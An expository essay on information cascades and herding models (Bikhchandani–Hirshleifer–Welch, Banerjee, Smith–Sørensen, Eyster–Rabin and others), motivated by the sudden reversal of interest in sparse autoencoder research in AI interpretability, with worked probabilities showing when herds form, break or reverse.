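# The fragility of information cascades and sudden reversals in the popularity of research topics

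## How an information cascade forms

Topics in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, can attract many researchers within a few years and then lose prominent ones almost overnight. A recent example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a few active units from a very large dictionary, so that each unit might stand for one recognisable concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs on language tasks alone. Yet the method lost a prominent backer in March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results and stopped treating fundamental SAE research as a priority. Such news leads observers to ask whether so many researchers ever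 had good reasons to work on the topic. In the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one outsider judged a different set of critical papers by how many people worked on SAEs. The outsider reasoned that about half of the research into the inner workings of neural networks was on SAEs, and that "it seems unlikely to me that so many talented people went astray."

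Treating other people's choices as evidence is sensible, but it can fail badly when everyone does it, and the theory of information cascades explains how. In an information cascade, people choose the same action regardless of their private signals. A private signal is a piece of imperfect evidence that only one person has. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named the idea and developed its standard model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Banerjee (1992) reached the same idea independently, using a different model, in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*.

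### The binary model

In a simple model, researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a new method. The method is worth either 1 or 0, with equal prior probability, and its value is the same for everyone regardless of how many others adopt. Adopting costs 1/2, so a researcher adopts if she thinks the method is more likely than not to work, and tosses a fair coin if she is indifferent. Each researcher has one private signal, high or low, which matches the truth with probability $p > 1/2$. Given the truth, the signals are independent. Each researcher sees all earlier choices but none of the earlier signals. Everyone reasons by Bayes' rule and knows that everyone else does.

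Because all signals are equally accurate, one high and one low signal cancel exactly. Only the surplus of one over the other matters.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a literature survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it, and anyone who sees her choice knows her signal. Suppose she adopts. If Bob's signal is high, he has two high signals and also adopts. If his signal is low, it cancels Ann's, which leaves him at even odds, so he tosses a coin.

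Carol's decision depends on whether Ann and Bob made the same choice. If Ann adopted and Bob rejected, Carol can work out that their signals were opposite, because Bob would have adopted too if his signal had matched Ann's. The two signals cancel out, so Carol, like Ann, has only her own signal to follow.

If both adopted, Carol knows that Ann's signal was high. Bob's was probably high too, though he may have had a low one and a coin that landed on "adopt". Now suppose Carol's own signal is low. It cancels Ann's, but Bob's choice is still evidence for adopting, because he adopts more often with a high signal than with a low one. So Carol adopts despite her own signal. She would also have adopted with a high signal, so her choice no longer depends on her signal, and a cascade has begun.

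When $p = 0.7$, Carol adopts despite a low signal by only a thin margin. If the method works, Ann and Bob both adopt with probability $0.7 \times (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595$. If it does not work, they both adopt with probability $0.3 \times (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195$. After two adoptions, the social belief, meaning the probability that a person would assign from others' actions and any public evidence alone, is $0.595/(0.595 + 0.195)$, or about 0.75. A low signal reduces Carol's belief to about 0.57. This is still more than a half, so she adopts, and the model does not include an option to adopt hesitantly.

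Dan, who is fourth, knows that Carol would have adopted whatever her signal was, so her choice gives him no information and he faces the same problem she did. The same is true for everyone after him. The hundredth person sees 99 adoptions in a row and, if she reasons correctly, holds the same social belief of 0.75 that Carol held after two.

A cascade starts once adoptions outnumber rejections by two, or the reverse. Until then, the count returns to even after every second person. Two people fail to start a cascade only when their signals differ and Bob's coin goes against Ann's choice, which has probability $2p(1-p) \times 1/2 = p(1-p)$. For an even number of people $n$, the probability that no cascade has begun is $[p(1-p)]^{n/2}$. At $p = 0.7$, this is 0.21 after two people, 0.044 after four and about 0.0004 after ten, and a cascade starts after about two and a half choices on average.

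Bikhchandani and colleagues also derived how often the crowd settles on the wrong action:

$$\frac{(2-p)(1-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

At $p = 0.7$ this comes to about 0.25. A researcher who ignored everybody else and followed her own signal would be wrong with probability 0.30. So the chance to watch an unlimited number of competent predecessors, all of them honest and all with evidence of their own, takes five percentage points off the error rate. The same formulas at other accuracies:

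| Accuracy of one signal | No cascade after two people | No cascade after ten people | Cascade on the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.0008 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.0004 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.000006 | 0.06 |

Even when signals are little better than guesses, a cascade still forms almost at once, and it is wrong almost half the time.

Some wrong cascades arise because indifferent people flip a coin. If they all followed their own signals instead, two matching choices would always mean two matching signals, and at $p = 0.7$ the chance of a wrong cascade would drop to about 0.16. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a person, Bob, who behaves this way because he slightly overrates his own evidence. This helps everyone after him, but a cascade still forms eventually with probability one.

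The order in which people choose also matters. If Ann's accuracy is 0.71 and everyone else's is 0.70, Bob defers to her even when his signal disagrees, and so does everyone after him. The whole crowd's choice then depends on a single signal and is right 71 percent of the time instead of 75. If Ann were slightly less accurate than the others, Bob would use his own signal and later people would have more to learn from. This matters in science, where the best-equipped group often moves first. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that few physicists can check the evidence for every major theory, and they expected a theory's adoption to depend on the reputation of its early advocates.

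### When people can see the evidence itself

All of this depends on researchers seeing earlier choices but not the signals behind them. If each researcher could also see every earlier signal, nothing would change until the point where a cascade would start. After that point, later researchers would keep learning from each new signal, even when its owner acted against it.

Suppose the first two people in line get high signals and the next three get low ones. If people can see only earlier actions, all five adopt, and so does everyone after them, no matter how many low signals follow. If people can see earlier signals, Carol, who is third, still adopts because there are two high signals against her low one. Dan has a tie and tosses a coin. Eve counts three low signals against two high ones and rejects.

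When people share their signals, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. With $p = 0.7$, the majority of eleven signals is right about 92 percent of the time and the majority of twenty-five about 98 percent. When people see only each other's actions, accuracy stays at 75 percent however large the group becomes. The cascade therefore captures about 18 percent of the improvement over a person's own accuracy that full sharing would bring. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in the survey that this share stays below one half for any signal accuracy short of perfect.

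Research falls between the two cases. Published experiments are visible to everyone, which is the favourable case. An abandoned pilot study or a graduate student's unwritten doubt usually stays private, while anyone can see the choice of topic from a list of papers. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues treated the condition that people observe each other's actions but do not talk as less important, because actions are often more credible than talk. That seems too relaxed for research, where people communicate by setting out their evidence. How well the model fits a research field depends on how much of the relevant evidence is never published, which can differ a great deal between topics.

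### Cascades and herds

A herd is a run of people who all take the same action. Whether they are also in a cascade depends on how their choices relate to their evidence, which an onlooker usually cannot see.

A herd can form without a cascade. If a hundred researchers each test a method, find that it works, and adopt it, the number of adopters is excellent evidence that the method works. In a cascade, a hundred adoptions provide only the evidence that Ann and Bob had. The outsider who doubted that so many talented people could go astray needed to know how many of them had checked for themselves, which cannot be inferred from the size of the field.

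A herd can also form without a cascade when private signals can be arbitrarily strong. No social belief is then extreme enough to make everyone follow it regardless of their own signal, so each person keeps some chance of breaking away. According to a 2000 result by Smith and Sørensen, reported in the survey, a herd still forms, and it forms on the correct action.

The reverse can also happen when there is a payoff externality, meaning that other people's choices affect what one's own choice is worth. If a topic becomes so crowded that the next researcher expects almost no credit for working on it, she may stay out even if her own signal indicates that the method works. Her choice ends the run of people joining the topic, but she is still in a cascade because her choice does not depend on her signal.

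### Banerjee's version

Banerjee describes two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows there is a 51 percent chance that A is better. A hundred people arrive in turn, each with a private signal of equal quality, and 99 of the signals favour B. The one person whose signal favours A happens to arrive first and chooses A. The second person's signal favours B and cancels out the first person's, so she relies on the 51 percent and also chooses A. Everyone after her does the same, although the hundred signals together make it practically certain that B is better. A single choice is enough to start a cascade here because A's small initial advantage settles the tie that Bob settled with a coin.

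In Banerjee's formal model, people choose from all the points on a line from 0 to 1, rather than from two options. Exactly one point is right and yields a reward, and every other point yields nothing, however close it is. Each person receives a signal with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise has no evidence of her own. A signal gives the right point with probability $\beta$ and a random point otherwise. Nobody can tell whether an earlier person had a signal or was copying. Banerjee chose tie-breaking rules that make herding as unlikely as possible, so a person who is indifferent between her own signal and somebody else's choice follows her own signal.

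Herding still occurs. Suppose the first two people pick the same point, other than 0. The first must have had a signal, because by convention an uninformed first person picks 0. The second either received the same signal, in which case both are right, since two false signals almost never coincide, or had no signal and copied the first. A third person whose signal indicates a different point cannot tell which happened. But the second person is more likely to match the first if the first was right, so the first person's signal is more likely to be correct than the third person's. The third person therefore ignores her own signal and picks the same point as the others.

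In a large population, the probability that nobody ever finds the right option is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha(1-\beta)}$$

In Banerjee's model, $\alpha$ is the chance that a person receives a signal and $\beta$ is the chance that a signal is correct. If both are one half, the chance that nobody chooses the right option is one in three, no matter how long the line. If the same people chose without seeing one another, about a quarter of them would choose correctly. Banerjee called the harm each follower does to those behind her the "herd externality", and he showed that a large enough population does better on average if its first members cannot watch each other.

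Wrong cascades in this model depend on the rule that a near miss earns no reward. If being nearly right were rewarded nearly as well as being exactly right, each person would adjust her choice slightly towards her own signal, later people could infer the signal from the choice, and the crowd would converge on the truth. In the binary model, having only two actions blocks information in the same way. Researchers do have intermediate options, such as a side project or one student's thesis, but these do not necessarily let more information through. In an example in the 2021 survey, where $p$ is 0.7 and larger mistakes are penalized more, when there is a single halfway option, everyone chooses it regardless of their signals, and nobody learns anything. With five evenly spaced options, the typical error falls from 0.5 to under 0.2.

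Banerjee's opening examples include academics who choose a topic because it is currently "hot". To address the objection that academia rewards originality, he extended the model so that the first person to pick the right option receives a larger reward than those who pick it later. People with signals then hold out longer before joining a crowd. People without signals still follow, though, and the crowd behind an option can grow until even a researcher with a signal gives up the larger reward and joins it. If the extra reward for being first is modest, people with signals join as early as they would without it.

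## Why a small public signal can break a long herd

When signals are 70 percent accurate, two adoptions raise the social belief to about 0.75, and a million more adoptions do not change it. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues concluded from this, in their Result 3, that a small amount of public information can shatter a cascade that has lasted a long time. A public signal is imperfect evidence that everyone sees at the same time, such as a published experiment. By a small amount they meant a public signal less informative than the private signal each person in the herd already has.

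### How accurate the public signal must be

The proof is easiest in odds, which are the probability that the method works divided by the probability that it does not. The odds start at 1, and each piece of evidence multiplies them by a factor. A high signal multiplies them by $p/(1-p)$, which is 2.33 at $p = 0.7$, and a low signal divides them by the same factor.

Ann's adoption reveals a high signal, so it contributes the full factor $p/(1-p)$. Bob's contributes less, because of the coin. Once Ann has adopted, he adopts with probability $(1+p)/2$ if the method works and $(2-p)/2$ if it does not, so his choice contributes the factor $(1+p)/(2-p)$. Everyone from Carol onwards is in the cascade and contributes a factor of 1. The odds after any number of adoptions are therefore

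$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1+p}{2-p}$$

At $p = 0.7$ this is 3.05, which is the social belief of 0.75.

Now take the thousandth person and give her a low signal. It cancels Ann's high one exactly, which leaves her with Bob's factor alone. Her odds are 1.31 and her belief is $(1+p)/3$, or about 0.567. Suppose that a public signal of accuracy $q$ then comes out against the method. It divides her odds by $q/(1-q)$, and they fall below 1 if

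$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{1+p}{2-p}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q > \frac{1+p}{3}$$

She now rejects. She would still have adopted if her private signal had been high, unless the public signal was very strong. Her choice depends on her private signal again, so the cascade has broken.

The threshold $(1+p)/3$ is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is above one half, which is always true in this model. So a public signal less accurate than a private one can always break the cascade, which proves Result 3. At $p = 0.7$, any public signal with accuracy above 0.567 is enough. At $p = 0.9$, the herd's social belief is 0.94, but a public signal that is right 64 percent of the time still breaks the cascade.

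The depth of a cascade is the amount of contrary evidence needed before people use their private signals again. Here it equals the evidence in Bob's choice, the last one before the cascade began. Measured in log odds, which add across separate pieces of evidence, the evidence in Bob's choice at $p = 0.7$ is slightly less than a third of that in one private signal. Depth does not grow with the number of followers, whereas a herd that rests on sanctions or payoff externalities becomes harder to break as it grows. Contrary public signals that are each too weak to break the cascade can break it together, and three of accuracy 0.53 are enough.

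### Ties and the definition of fragility

How small the public signal can be depends on what people do when they are indifferent, and theorists have made different choices. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, assume that an indifferent person follows her own signal. Huang (2022), in *Action Volatility in a Changing World*, has her copy the person before her. Applied to the binary model at $p = 0.7$, the three rules give these results:

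| What an indifferent person does | Social belief in the herd | Belief of a follower with a contrary signal | Accuracy that a contrary public signal needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the person before her | 0.70 | 0.50 | Anything above 0.50 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.75 | 0.57 | Above 0.567 |
| Follows her own signal | 0.84 | 0.70 | At least 0.70 |

If indifferent people follow their own signals, a public signal weaker than a private one cannot break the cascade. Strictly read, Result 3 therefore holds only if indifferent people flip a coin or copy others. A looser version holds under all three rules if the public signal is as strong as a private one, however long the cascade has lasted.

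Bikhchandani and colleagues based their formal definition of fragility on the looser claim in the 2021 working paper of their survey. They call a cascade fragile if a single public disclosure, with the same distribution as one person's private signal, would break it with positive probability, meaning that the next person's action would depend on her own signal. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2024 still lists the fragility of mass behaviour among the possible outcomes of social learning.

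The definition is weaker than the word "fragile" may suggest. The disclosure is hypothetical, so a fragile cascade can last forever if no news comes. The disclosure may also favour the herd, in which case nobody changes what they do. In the binary model at $p = 0.7$, a fresh public signal of the same accuracy has a 0.40 probability of contradicting an adoption herd and so breaking it. The definition also does not require anyone to end up making the opposite choice.

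### Why the evidence has to be public

Even if the method works, three people in ten have a private signal against it at $p = 0.7$, but in a cascade they adopt it anyway. A person who somehow had two such signals would reject it. Her rejection would not help others who did not know about her two signals, because Bikhchandani and colleagues assume in their 1992 model that people treat an unexpected choice as if it were the expected one.

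If everyone knows that a newcomer is well informed, her choice can act as a public signal. At $p = 0.7$, a newcomer whose accuracy is known to be above 0.753 follows her own low signal instead of the herd, and her rejection reveals that signal to everyone after her. This is why Bikhchandani and colleagues thought it might be better for the best-informed people to choose late, though they found it hard to see how that order would arise by itself.

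Peres and colleagues asked how many people who ignore the herd it would take to break a wrong one. In their model, the person in place $t$ is, with some probability, a "revealer" who acts only on her own signal. Nobody knows who the revealers are, but everyone knows how common they are. If private signals are right 70% of the time ($p = 0.7$), then on average seven in ten revealers go against the herd when it is wrong, and only three in ten when it is right, so later people can judge the herd by counting the dissenters.

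Peres and colleagues proved that the share of revealers should ideally fall in proportion to $1/t$, and that the probability of a mistake then falls in proportion to $1/t$ as well. For signals of accuracy 0.7, the share is about $24/t$ by their formula. The thousandth person would be a revealer with probability 2.4 percent, and the first million people would include fewer than 300 revealers. If revealers become rare so quickly that only finitely many ever appear, a wrong cascade can still last forever.

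### Breaking and reversing

When a cascade breaks, people can act on their private signals again. They may well herd on the same action as before, and the cascade reverses only if a new one forms on the opposite action.

In an adoption herd at $p = 0.7$, one contrary public signal, also of accuracy 0.7, lowers the odds from 3.05 to 1.31. The odds still favour adopting, but the next person follows her own signal. If she adopts, the odds return to 3.05 and the old cascade resumes. If she rejects, the odds fall to 0.56, which favours rejecting, and the person after her also follows her own signal. If that person also rejects, the odds fall to 0.24, which is low enough that even a high signal cannot persuade anyone to adopt, and a rejection cascade begins. If that person adopts, the odds return to 1.31.

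So there are only two states to keep track of until a new cascade starts. Let $\ell$ be the probability that the next private signal is low. Let $R_1$ be the probability of an eventual reversal when the odds lean towards adopting, and $R_2$ the same probability when they lean towards rejecting. Then

$$R_1 = \ell R_2, \qquad R_2 = \ell + (1-\ell)R_1$$

and substituting the second equation into the first gives

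$$R_1 = \frac{\ell^2}{1-\ell(1-\ell)}$$

If the method does not work, $\ell$ is 0.7 and the herd reverses with probability $0.49/0.79$, or about 0.62. If it does work, $\ell$ is 0.3 and the probability is $0.09/0.79$, or about 0.11.

A bad method therefore survives a correct negative result 38 percent of the time. If the field carries on as before, an observer cannot infer that the result was mistaken or that anyone answered it. An observer who does not know whether the method works should expect a reversal only about one time in three. The pause is also short, with an average of about two people using their own signals before a new cascade starts.

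Those two people still improve accuracy considerably. Just after the public signal, adopting is right with probability 0.567. The herd that forms next is right with probability 0.77, whichever action it settles on.

A stronger public signal does not steadily raise the chance of a reversal. The chance goes up in steps, because all that matters is which way the next few people lean:

| Accuracy of the contrary public signal | What the next person does | Chance of reversal if the method does not work | Chance of reversal if it works |
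|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.567 | Adopts, whatever her signal | 0 | 0 |
| 0.567 to 0.753 | Follows her own signal | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 0.753 to 0.877 | Follows her own signal | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Above 0.877 | Rejects, whatever her signal | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the herd reverses immediately, without anyone using her own evidence. The new cascade then rests mostly on one public signal, so if that signal was wrong, researchers have abandoned a good method.

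### More than one public signal

Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that people eventually settle on the right action if there is always some minimum chance of another public signal before each choice. Because this could take a very long time, they also simulated a line of 1,000 people with signals of accuracy 0.75. The thousandth person was in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 with no public signals, 0.86 with one expected over the whole line, and 0.98 with ten expected.

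One release helps because it is much more likely to overturn a wrong herd than a right one. A public signal of accuracy 0.75 contradicts a wrong herd with probability 0.75, and by the recursion above, the contradiction then causes a reversal with probability 0.69. The signal therefore overturns a wrong herd about 52 percent of the time. It contradicts a right herd with probability 0.25 and then causes a reversal with probability 0.08, so it overturns a right herd only about 2 percent of the time.

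Public signals also make the surviving herd harder to break. After one favourable public signal at $p = 0.7$, the social belief is 0.877. One contrary signal lowers it only to 0.75, so the cascade continues and is no longer fragile by the survey's definition. In the simulation with accuracy 0.65 and ten expected releases, the high signals that people could infer after 1,000 choices outnumbered the low ones by 4.6 on average, whereas a cascade with no releases rests on a surplus of two at most. How easily a herd will break therefore depends on how much public evidence has favoured it since it began, which can't be judged from the number of members.

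The 1992 paper has few real cases of a herd that broke. One comes from a New Mexico village where 84 growers were introduced to a new hybrid corn in 1945. It yielded three times as much as the old seed, and by 1947 60 percent of the growers had adopted it. Two years later only 3 percent still used it, because the villagers thought it tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer this as a possible wrong cascade that corrected itself. But the growers could taste the corn themselves, which gave many of them strong new evidence, and that can explain why they stopped without a small public signal.

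Oat bran is closer to the model. Early medical reports that it lowers cholesterol made it suddenly popular. A new study contradicted them and, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues, ended the fad. A further study then suggested that oat bran was moderately effective, but they do not report whether shoppers went back to it. If the last study was right, the one that ended the fad had turned people away from something that worked, which is the 11 percent case in the recursion above. The example is imperfect because published reports started the fad, and shoppers may have been following those reports rather than each other.

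Bikhchandani and colleagues found that once a cascade has begun, everyone welcomes more public information, because they learn nothing new from the choices they see. But public information released before the first choice can do harm. In their example, a public signal of accuracy 0.51 changes what the first person does when her evidence is middling, so her choice reveals less about what she knew. The second person's expected gain falls from 0.0425 to 0.0311, even though he has also seen the public signal. They concluded that sketchy early announcements about foods such as oat bran may do more harm than good.

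### When the right choice may have changed

A herd can also break without new public evidence if people suspect that circumstances have changed. In the example behind Result 4, private signals have accuracy 0.9 and the value of adopting stays fixed for the first 100 people. Just before the 101st person chooses, the value has a 10 percent chance of being redrawn, with both possible values equally likely, so the right choice changes with probability 0.05. Nobody can see whether the value was redrawn.

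By then there is almost certainly a cascade, with a social belief of 0.94 that the herd's action is right. The possible redraw lowers this to 0.896. If person 101 has a contrary signal, her belief in the herd's action falls to 0.488, just under a half, so she breaks away. If person 102 also has a contrary signal, the cascade reverses. Two contrary signals in a row have probability 0.0935, so Bikhchandani and colleagues say that behaviour reverses with at least that probability, which is 87 percent higher than the probability that the right choice changes. This figure leaves out slower ways for the cascade to reverse, and including them raises it to about 0.103. If people could see each other's signals, behaviour would change with a probability very close to 0.05.

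Bikhchandani and colleagues call such swings fads and describe them as "seemingly whimsical", but most of them move people to the right choice. Of the 0.0935 probability of a swing, about 0.047 comes from herds that were wrong from the start and correct themselves even though the right choice has not changed. Another 0.038 comes from herds that switch after the right choice has changed. Only 0.009 comes from people who abandon an action that was right and still is.

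Result 4 also needs very accurate signals. With the same 10 percent chance of a redraw, the herd breaks only if $p$ is above about 0.887, just below the example's 0.9. At $p = 0.7$, person 101 would still give the herd's action a 0.53 probability of being right after a contrary signal, so she would copy the others and the chance of a reversal would be zero. In the first 2021 version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues repeat the 0.0935 figure without stating the signal accuracy it depends on. At $p = 0.7$, the chance that the right choice has changed must be above 0.105 before anyone reacts, and once it is, behaviour reverses with probability about 0.27.

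The general idea still holds despite these limits if change is always possible. In Huang's model, the right choice has a small fixed probability of switching before each decision. Old choices slowly go out of date, so the social belief drifts back towards a half during a cascade until people start using their own signals again. If signals are 80% accurate and the right choice switches once every 100 periods on average, no cascade can last for more than 19 people.

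Huang proved that in the long run actions change less often than private signals do but more often than the right choice does. In the same example, signals change about every three periods, and the average time between changes of action is somewhere between three and 44 periods. People therefore switch more than twice as often as the right choice changes, although all of them are reasoning correctly. Huang also found that letting people see each other's signals can make them switch more or less often, depending on how accurate the signals are and how often the right choice changes.

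## When a herd resists new information

The standard model's assumptions allow a weak public signal to break a cascade. Followers know how little evidence the herd's choices provide, their private signals are never very strong, and they all copy when copying makes sense. The method either works or does not, and nobody gains or loses from the number of other adopters. Real groups can depart from each assumption, and most departures make a herd harder to break.

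### Followers who count heads

Followers in the standard model know that only the first two adoptions carry evidence. In *Naïve herding in rich-information settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) studied less careful followers, who count every adoption as evidence because they believe that each earlier person's action reflects only that person's private information.

In the binary model, naive followers and correct reasoners make the same choices until news arrives, so someone who sees only their choices cannot tell them apart before then.

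What differs is how sure they are. After ten adoptions at $p = 0.7$, a naive follower counts ten high signals and puts the odds that the method works at

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{10} \approx 4{,}800$$

to 1, when the correct odds are about 3 to 1. If his own signal is low, nine contrary public signals of accuracy 0.7 only bring him to indifference, whereas one is enough to make a correct reasoner with a low signal reject. Even a contrary public result that is right 99 percent of the time leaves him at about 21 to 1 in favour of adopting.

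Each new adoption adds one to the number of contrary results needed to reverse the herd. When the herd is wrong, seven in ten public results are contrary and three are favourable, so the average result weakens the apparent case for the topic by the equivalent of 0.4 private signals, while each adoption strengthens it by one. Followers therefore grow more confident in the wrong choice unless more than 2.5 public results appear for every new adopter. Few research topics could produce independent tests at that rate. The outsider who doubted that so many talented people could be wrong was close to treating each adopter as separate evidence.

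Eyster and Rabin's main result concerns settings so rich in information that people who reason correctly never herd on the wrong action. Suppose each person's action reveals exactly what she believes, in log odds, and let $s_n$ be the evidence in the $n$th person's private signal. Ann's action shows $s_1$ and Bob's shows $s_1 + s_2$. Carol should copy Bob's belief and add her own evidence. If she is naive, she instead adds both actions to her own signal and arrives at $2s_1 + s_2 + s_3$. Dan, if he is also naive, arrives at $4s_1 + 2s_2 + s_3 + s_4$. The weight on Ann's signal doubles with each further person. The tenth person gives it 256 times the weight of her own, which is as much as the other nine signals get together.

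Eyster and Rabin found that naive followers become fully confident even when they are wrong, and that watching others can harm them on average. They later showed that correct reasoning almost always calls for limited imitation and often for some "anti-imitation" (described in Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin 2022). Suppose people act in pairs and each pair sees the pairs before it. Both actions in the second pair already reflect the first pair's signals, so to count every signal once, a person in the third pair has to add up the second pair's actions and subtract the first pair's. Followers in the binary model have a simpler task, but they must still see that everyone from Carol onwards was copying.

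Bendor, Huberman and Wu (2018), in *Management Fads, Pedagogies, and other Soft Technologies*, gave up Bayesian reasoning altogether. In their model, a person picks option A with probability

$$\alpha r + (1-\alpha)F$$

where $F$ is the share of earlier people who picked A, $r$ is the probability that she would pick A with nobody to copy, and $\alpha$ is the weight she gives to her own judgement. Public news in favour of A raises $r$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a rise in $r$ from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the next person only five percentage points more likely to pick A. Bendor and colleagues simulated this change after 500 choices and the share of A hardly moved. By their approximation, a share that had settled at 20 percent would reach only about 23 percent after 500 more choices. They call the fragility of cascades "an artifact of unrealistic assumptions of hyper-rationality".

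Bendor and colleagues are right that a herd is fragile only if its followers understand herds, but their own model rules out a sudden exit because every choice is final. This conflicts with their opening example, the Quality Circle, a small group of employees who meet to solve problems at work. By the figures they cite, perhaps 90 percent of the Fortune 500 had adopted Quality Circles by 1985, and more than 80 percent of the adopters had dropped them by 1987, with little hard evidence either way. They suggest that a new innovation can unsettle a herd by restarting the process, but they do not model this.

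### When private evidence can be very strong

Smith and Sørensen showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000) that wrong herds last only if private signals are bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how sure any one signal can make someone by itself. At $p = 0.7$, that limit is 70 percent.

The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives an example of an unbounded signal that shows why. The signal $s$ is a number between 0 and 1, with density $2s$ if the method works and $2 - 2s$ if it does not. A person with only this signal believes that the method works with probability $s$, so signals near 0 or 1 are almost conclusive, but they are rare.

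Let $\lambda$ be the odds that the method works, judging from earlier choices alone. The next person rejects if her signal is below $1/(1+\lambda)$. Comparing how likely each choice is under the two densities gives a simple rule. An adoption raises the odds from $\lambda$ to $\lambda + 2$, and a rejection changes them to

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda}$$

which is always less than one half. A hundred adoptions in a row bring the odds to 201 to 1. A single rejection then brings them to about 1 to 2, so the next person leans towards rejecting. Everyone knows that only a person with extremely strong evidence would have left a herd of that size. Smith and Sørensen's overturning principle generalises this. A person who acts has seen everything that the next person sees, plus a signal of her own, so whatever she chose looks best to the next person before he consults his own signal.

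If the method does not work, the probability that the first $n$ people all adopt it is close to $1/(\pi n)$, or about 3 percent for ten people and 0.3 percent for a hundred. This probability falls to zero as $n$ grows, so somebody eventually rejects the method, but it falls so slowly that the average wait for the first rejection is infinite. If the method does work, everyone adopts it from the start with probability $2/\pi$, or about 0.64.

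A weak public signal has little effect on such a herd. After ten adoptions, the odds that the method works are 21 to 1, and a contrary public signal with accuracy 0.7 lowers them to 9 to 1. If the method does not work, that signal raises the next person's probability of rejecting it from 9 percent to 19 percent. After a hundred adoptions, the same signal raises it only from 1 percent to 2.3 percent. A single dissenter weakens this kind of herd far more than a weak public result does, whereas followers in the standard model ignore an ordinary dissenter.

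Followers learn less from a dissenter's choice if they think she may simply have made a mistake. In some cases, though, being in the minority is itself a sign of knowledge. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a result by Callander and Hörner in which one of three diners is a local who knows whether a restaurant is good, while the other two are tourists with very poor information. A fourth diner learns that two went in and one did not, but not in what order. If the local had chosen first, both tourists would have copied him and the choice would have been unanimous. The lone dissenter is therefore more likely to be the local, and the fourth diner should follow him.

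Nobody can tell from data whether extremely strong signals are very rare or do not exist, so Bikhchandani and colleagues treat the choice between these assumptions largely as a matter of convenience. The effort needed to get a signal probably matters more for research, where a private signal may take weeks of experiments. If testing takes even a little effort, people stop once the crowd seems reliable enough, and wrong cascades can occur again. In the binary model with this added effort, Bob has no reason to test after Ann has adopted, since a low signal would only make him indifferent. Nobody after him tests either. The herd's choice then depends only on Ann's signal, so one contrary public result of the same accuracy cancels it and makes a test that takes little effort worth running again.

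### People who ignore the crowd

Peres and colleagues balanced two kinds of error to find the best share of revealers, the people who act only on their own signals. At place $t$ in the line, that share is $c/t$, for a constant $c$.

The first comes from the revealers, who are each wrong with probability 0.3 when $p = 0.7$ and so add $0.3c/t$ to the probability of a mistake at place $t$. If the share of revealers fell more slowly, such as $1/\sqrt{t}$, this error would stay high for longer.

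The second comes from everyone else, who may misread the number of dissenters. If the share is $c/t$, the first $t$ people include roughly $c \ln t$ revealers. About $0.7c \ln t$ of them dissent if the herd is wrong, and about $0.3c \ln t$ if it is right. The probability of mistaking one case for the other falls exponentially with these counts, which grow with $\ln t$, so it falls as a power of $t$, roughly $t^{-c/24}$ at this accuracy.

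If $c$ is below 24, followers' misreadings fall more slowly than $1/t$ and eventually account for most of the error. If $c$ is well above 24, followers hardly ever misread the herd, but revealers make more mistakes than necessary. When $c$ is near 24, the total error falls to about $7/t$. The thousandth person then has about a 0.7 percent chance of being wrong, compared with about 16 percent in the same model without revealers.

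Peres and colleagues point to an earlier model by Bernardo and Welch with overconfident "entrepreneurs". In that model, people are certain to learn the truth eventually only if the entrepreneurs ignore the crowd completely. If they still give it some weight, a wrong cascade can last.

An old herd that includes revealers also resists a weak public signal, with good reason. Its followers have seen how few people dissent, and this evidence gets stronger as the herd grows.

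People can interpret dissent only if they know how many dissenters to expect. In a 2016 model by Bohren, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, a fixed share of people never see what others chose, and the rest may misjudge that share. If their estimate is roughly right, they eventually choose correctly. If they think more people decide independently than really do, they become certain of whichever action gets ahead, even if it is wrong. Bohren notes that such people can give a long run of identical choices too much weight relative to expert scientific opinion. If they instead think that almost everybody copies, a few dissenters unsettle them, and their beliefs fluctuate forever. A field whose members assume that most of their colleagues are copying might therefore change direction too easily.

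### More than two possibilities

In the two-state model, where a method either works or does not, whether wrong herds can last does not depend on the starting probabilities, as long as neither is zero. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) shows that it can depend on them when there are three states.

Chen's example has three states and two actions. It could describe a method that is good for a first task, good for a second task, or useless, so adopting it is right in two of the three states. A private signal can almost rule out either use, but no signal can almost rule out both.

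Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the odds of the first and second use, each against the method being useless. A cascade on adopting begins when both are at least 1, because a signal that rules out one use still leaves the other as a sufficient reason to adopt. The probability that the method is useless could still be as high as one third.

Whether people get stuck herding on a useless method depends on their initial beliefs. Suppose they start by giving each of the method's two possible uses a probability of 3/14 and uselessness a probability of 8/14. As long as people keep adopting the method, the odds of each use against uselessness rise together towards 1, and the herd can last forever even if the method is useless.

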